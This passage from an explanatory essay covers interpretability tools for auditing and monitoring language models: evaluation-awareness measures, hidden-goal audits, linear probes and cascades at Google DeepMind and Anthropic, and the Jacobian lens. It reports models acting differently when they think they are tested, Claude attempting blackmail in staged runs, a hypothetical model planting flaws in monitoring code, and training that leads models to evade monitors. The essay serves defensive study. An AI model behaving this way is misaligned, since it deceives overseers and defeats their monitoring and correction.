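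These percentages are the share of transcripts in which at least one description mentioned an evaluation, which is different from how often Claude believed it was in a test. The researchers described the activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript, so if one description in a thousand mentioned an evaluation by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would count for that reason alone. The method can also miss real awareness. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, it detected awareness less often than Claude mentioned it openly, because the sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage.

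The difference between tests and real use is more informative than either figure alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the NLA's measure in two ways. Steering Claude towards or away from evaluation awareness moved it in the expected direction. Making the prompts in 11 evaluations look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in every case, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

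A simpler method would be to ask Claude afterwards whether it had been in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the question might prompt Claude to notice clues it had missed at the time, and that a deceptive model could lie. These are good reasons to want another method, but comparing the two directly would still show how much the NLA adds.

The evaluation-awareness work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influenced Nanda used a much simpler white-box method. Anthropic's team compared the model's activations on prompts about being in a test with those on prompts about talking to a real user, and so found a pattern associated with being tested. Nanda, Smith and colleagues recount that the model showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but misbehaved about 8% of the time when the team subtracted this pattern from its activations. Steering can create faults as well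 as reveal them, as the false confessions in the auditing benchmark show, so 8% is not a reliable estimate of how often the model misbehaves in real use. The increase did show, however, that the original score of 0% was not good evidence of safety.

Anthropic has continued to publish findings of this kind in system cards, the reports that accompany its models. For the Claude Mythos 5 card, published in June 2026, it used interpretability tools to look for unstated evaluation awareness, for reasoning about how a grader would score an answer, and for negative emotions that the model did not express. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of these examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools. The finding that Lindsey cites from the later Claude Mythos 5.2 card, about solving problems without written reasoning, is a reason to want better interpretability tools, not a hidden problem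 that such tools uncovered.

### What it means to find nothing

Nanda argues that interpretability is better suited to investigating a suspicious action than to proving that a model is never deceptive. For instance, if a model inserts a security flaw into monitoring code, investigators can ask whether it was confused or acted deliberately. They have a specific event to explain and can check their answer by other methods. Proving that a model is never deceptive would require a nearly complete understanding of it, and Nanda told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

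An example shows how much the two results can differ. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 have a hidden harmful goal, and an audit that raises a false alarm for 1% of the harmless ones. The table shows how the audit's result should change the 10% chance that a given model has such a goal:

| Share of hidden goals the audit finds | Chance of a hidden goal after an alarm | Chance after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
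| 15% | 63% | 8.7% |
| 58% | 87% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 91% | 0.6% |

The first row uses the NLA's best result in the auditing game, and the second uses the best tool's average on the 56 models. With a detection rate of 15%, an alarm is cause for serious concern, but a clean result barely changes the estimated risk.

The advantage of an alarm depends on false alarms being rare. If the audit with a 15% detection rate also flagged 10% of harmless models, an alarm would raise the chance of a hidden goal only from 10% to 14%. But an alarm, unlike a clean result, gives investigators something specific to check. They can search the training data, edit prompts or use another tool, as Anthropic did with the Russian reply.

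Repeating an audit helps only if each run misses different things. Ten independent audits that each find 15% of hidden goals would together find about 80% of them, but if all ten examined the wrong layer, they might find none.

On the 56 models, the average success rate across all the tools was 51% for the easiest type of training and 22% for the hardest, and nobody knows which type most resembles the way a harmful goal might arise in a frontier model. A clean result can be strong evidence about a narrow problem, such as whether a model has recognised a particular kind of harmful request. Researchers can collect examples of such a problem and measure how many a detector misses, but they cannot do this for a kind of problem that nobody has thought of.

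## Which tools are cheap and reliable enough to monitor a deployed model?

Linear probes take little enough compute to run on every conversation, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic use them to screen for dangerous requests. Probes raise too many false alarms to be used alone, but they work well for selecting conversations to check with a model that takes more compute. They work best on narrow problems for which developers have plenty of examples. Monitoring a model's unspoken intentions is much harder, and no current tool does it reliably.

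### How a probe works and what it costs

A linear probe's weighted sum of the numbers in an activation gives a score, and a standard formula turns the score into a probability:

score = *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* + … + *b*

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

If the activation is (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (1, 0.5, −2) and *b* is 0.5, the score is 1 and the probability is 73%.

Researchers train the probe on activations from conversations already labelled harmful or harmless. The probe estimates the probability that each conversation is harmful. Its error is −ln(probability) for a harmful conversation and −ln(1 − probability) for a harmless one, so an estimate of 73% gives an error of 0.31 if the conversation is harmful and 1.31 if it is harmless. The researchers adjust the probe's weights to reduce this error, leaving the language model's weights unchanged. They then choose a threshold above which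 the probe raises an alarm.

The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds only its own arithmetic. With 8,192 numbers in each activation, that is 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 16,000 operations per token. A second language model has to read the whole conversation itself. For the 70-billion-weight model, the options compare like this:

| Monitor | Operations per token | Compared with running the model |
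|---|---|---|
| Probe on one layer | 16,000 | 1 part in 8.5 million |
| Probe on all 80 layers | 1.3 million | 1 part in 107,000 |
| Language model with 7 billion weights | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 10% |
| Language model of the same size | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 100% |
| Natural language autoencoder describing every token | 4 × 10¹³ | 300 times |

Probes are so cheap that their accuracy is the only serious question.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

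Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini. These requests are hard to detect because legitimate requests about security look similar. For example, a person who asks how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 may be a student.

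The researchers compared many probe designs with language models that simply read the prompt. Some of the test prompts were up to about a million tokens long, with a request placed before, after or among large amounts of code. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a reader, for the simplest probe, which averages its scores over all tokens, and for the probe that the researchers selected for further tests:

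| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Averaging probe | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding prompts flagged | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14% | 11% | 7% |
| Short attacks missed | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Long attacks missed | 6% | 99% | 3% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 14% | 63% | 26% |

The averaging probe missed nearly all the long attacks because the harmless text diluted its score. Suppose a harmful request of 100 tokens scores 5 at every token, and the 900,000 tokens of code around it score −1. The average is about −0.999, which looks harmless.

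The selected probe instead takes a weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest result, which in this example is 5. Using the highest score can also cause false alarms, because a long prompt contains more harmless tokens that might score highly by accident. One design that used the highest single-token scores caught every long attack but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much.

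### Ten bad conversations in a million

An error rate below 1% sounds low, but most conversations are harmless. Suppose that ten conversations in a million are bad, and that a monitor catches 90% of bad conversations and flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

10 × 0.9 = 9 bad conversations caught

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million. The selected Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of harmless coding prompts, or about 7,000 per million. Kramár and colleagues therefore counted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they set each probe's threshold.

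A developer could raise the threshold further, but the probe would then miss more attacks. It is usually better to accept the false alarms and have a more accurate monitor check them. In the example, suppose a language model reads the 1,009 flagged conversations, confirms 90% of the bad ones and clears 95% of the harmless ones:

| After this check | Bad conversations still flagged | Harmless conversations still flagged |
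|---|---|---|
| Probe | 9 | 1,000 |
| Language model | 8 | 50 |

At five minutes per conversation, people could review the remaining 58 in about five hours, compared with 84 hours for all 1,009. The language model reads only about 0.1% of the traffic, but it never receives the bad conversation that the probe missed. It therefore makes sense to set the probe's threshold low so that it flags many more conversations.

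Kramár and colleagues tested such an arrangement, called a cascade. It uses the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high and sends the rest to Gemini. When it sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it made fewer errors, weighted by type, than either the probe or Flash alone. It could also outperform Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide, so the savings are more certain than the gain in accuracy.

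### Anthropic's cascade for Claude

Anthropic uses a cascade to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version relied entirely on separate language models, which added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a replacement that starts with a linear probe on Claude's own activations. The probe reads every layer while Claude writes. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier made from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

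final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

This probe has to score each token as it appears, but each training label covers a whole exchange. Harmful exchanges often begin harmlessly, so treating every token in them as harmful during training would teach the probe to flag ordinary openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to the places where the probe's score was highest. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm. Both changes made the probe more accurate.

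Anthropic tested the whole system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording its decisions. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. It used about one-fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that reads everything, and 3.5% of that of Anthropic's previous system. If the previous system added about 24% to the cost of running Claude, as the 2025 version did, the new one adds less than 1%.

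The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the older figure represents only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Their own figure for the previous system is 0.073%, much closer to 0.05%. Even at 0.05%, a million queries would produce 500 refusals, and if only ten of the million queries were bad, at least 490 of those refusals would be mistakes.

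The combination works partly because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges in which testers tried to get past Claude's safeguards, the probe alone did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, and the two together did substantially better than either. The probe's and the classifier's mistakes overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. But the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific questions, which is another reason to have a second check.

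### What weakens a probe

A probe is trained on particular examples, so its error rate can rise when the traffic changes. The selected Gemini probe missed 9% of short attacks but 26% of those spread over several messages, although its training data included both kinds. Researchers can often extend a language model monitor to a new topic by changing its instructions, so it is a useful second check while they collect labelled examples for a probe.

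It is also hard to tell in advance which probe will perform best. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on one set of prompts. On a different set, another version often did much better.

A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations, and an updated model may represent the same concept by a different direction, so the developer has to retrain the probe after an update. Cunningham and colleagues used activations from Claude Sonnet 4 in their experiments and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the finished system. Retraining is cheap if the developer has kept the labelled conversations, but someone also has to measure the error rates again. A separate classifier that reads only text can start monitoring a new model immediately.

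The most serious limitation is a shortage of real examples. Experts can write thousands of realistic requests for help with a cyberattack, but developers have few confirmed cases of a deployed model secretly working against its users. If a probe catches 18 out of 20 such cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. Adding invented cases would narrow that range, but the probe might learn to recognise how people write them.

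Monitors also do worse on prompts written to get past them, and *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* reports that some training leads models to evade monitors.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens can suggest concepts that nobody has trained a probe to detect, at a small fraction of the cost of a natural language autoencoder. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It turns an activation into a ranked list of words the activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

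The lens relies on a Jacobian, a grid of numbers that records how small changes at one layer affect the final layer. If raising one number in an activation by 0.01 raises a number in the final activation by 0.02, the entry for that pair is 2. The researchers calculate these grids for 1,000 ordinary prompts. They include the effects on the same token and on later tokens, then average everything into one grid per layer:

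*J* = average of (change in final activation / change in activation at this layer)

To read an activation *h*, they multiply it by *J* and apply the model's usual last step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

word scores = *W* × norm(*J* × *h*)

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, and *W* is the grid that turns a final activation into word scores. The older logit lens skips *J*, in effect assuming that every layer represents words the same way, and its output is nonsense at many earlier layers. Averaging over many prompts helps separate a general tendency to say a word from the way any one prompt happens to use it.

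Reading one layer of the 70-billion-weight model, which has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, takes about 2.2 billion operations per token, or 1.6% of the computation used to run the model. Reading ten layers would take 16%. Watching for one chosen word takes as little computation as a probe, because *W* and *J* together give each word a fixed direction. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no labelled examples, but each new model needs its own grids.

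Anthropic's researchers tried the lens on the version of Claude with a planted motive to please reward models. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 even for ordinary prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a version without the motive, and the logit lens showed neither word. The result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which words mattered. An auditor would have had to pick them out of a list that also contained "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

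In another experiment, they removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it faced a staged opportunity for blackmail. The share of runs in which Claude said the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. The directions found with the lens therefore affected Claude's behaviour.

But a suspicious word alone doesn't show bad intent. "Fictional" also ranked highly when Claude was playing a character, and "dangerous" appeared when a user mentioned overdosing on a painkiller. An alarm for either word would flag many innocent conversations. The tests on models with planted problems used tens of prompts, far too few to measure a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand.

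The lens also misses a lot. It covers only concepts that fit in a single token. Its lists are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they mainly show the next word the model will write. Most of a model's features lie outside the patterns the lens reads, and the researchers acknowledge that a well-practised harmful behaviour might not appear in those patterns.

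Later work has made the lists more reliable. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that an activation strongly affects only some later positions, so averaging over all of them adds noise. Using only the strongest 10% to 20% of these connections significantly improved the results. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which sorts activations into groups, calculates a separate Jacobian for each and learns how much weight to give each group. In practice, the learned weights mostly discard the groups that produce poor lists.

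The J++ lens was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though Ayonrinde and Lindsey present the work as preliminary. The lens still uses one grid per layer, so it takes no more compute to run than the original. Neither improvement solves the problem of deciding which words should raise an alarm.

### Monitoring what a model does not write

Anthropic already runs monitors that translate activations into text, although Lindsey does not yet consider the underlying tools reliable enough to serve as a primary defence. Anthropic also uses a probe to screen every exchange for help with weapons, but that probe has a narrow task, thousands of labelled examples and a second check. A monitor for hidden intentions has few confirmed examples for training or testing.

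A cascade is also harder to build for reasoning that the model doesn't write down. If a probe flags a request for a dangerous chemical, a language model can check the alarm by reading the request. But if an activation monitor flags a secret plan to deceive someone, the transcript may contain no sign of the plan, and a language model reading it might dismiss a correct alarm. The second check has to be another white-box tool or an experiment, such as changing the prompt and rerunning the model. Activation verbalizers can help with a few selected tokens, but their descriptions often include made-up details.

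Developers still have reason to use imperfect monitors, because reading the model's written reasoning catches less when the model writes less of it down. Suppose a monitor that reads the reasoning catches 90% of bad actions that the reasoning mentions and 20% of those it does not. An activation monitor then catches 40% of the unmentioned actions that the first monitor missed:

| Bad actions mentioned in the reasoning | Caught by reading alone | Caught with both monitors |
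|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83% | 86% |
| 50% | 55% | 71% |

The same activation monitor adds about 3 percentage points when the model writes down most of its plans and 16 when it writes down only half of them.
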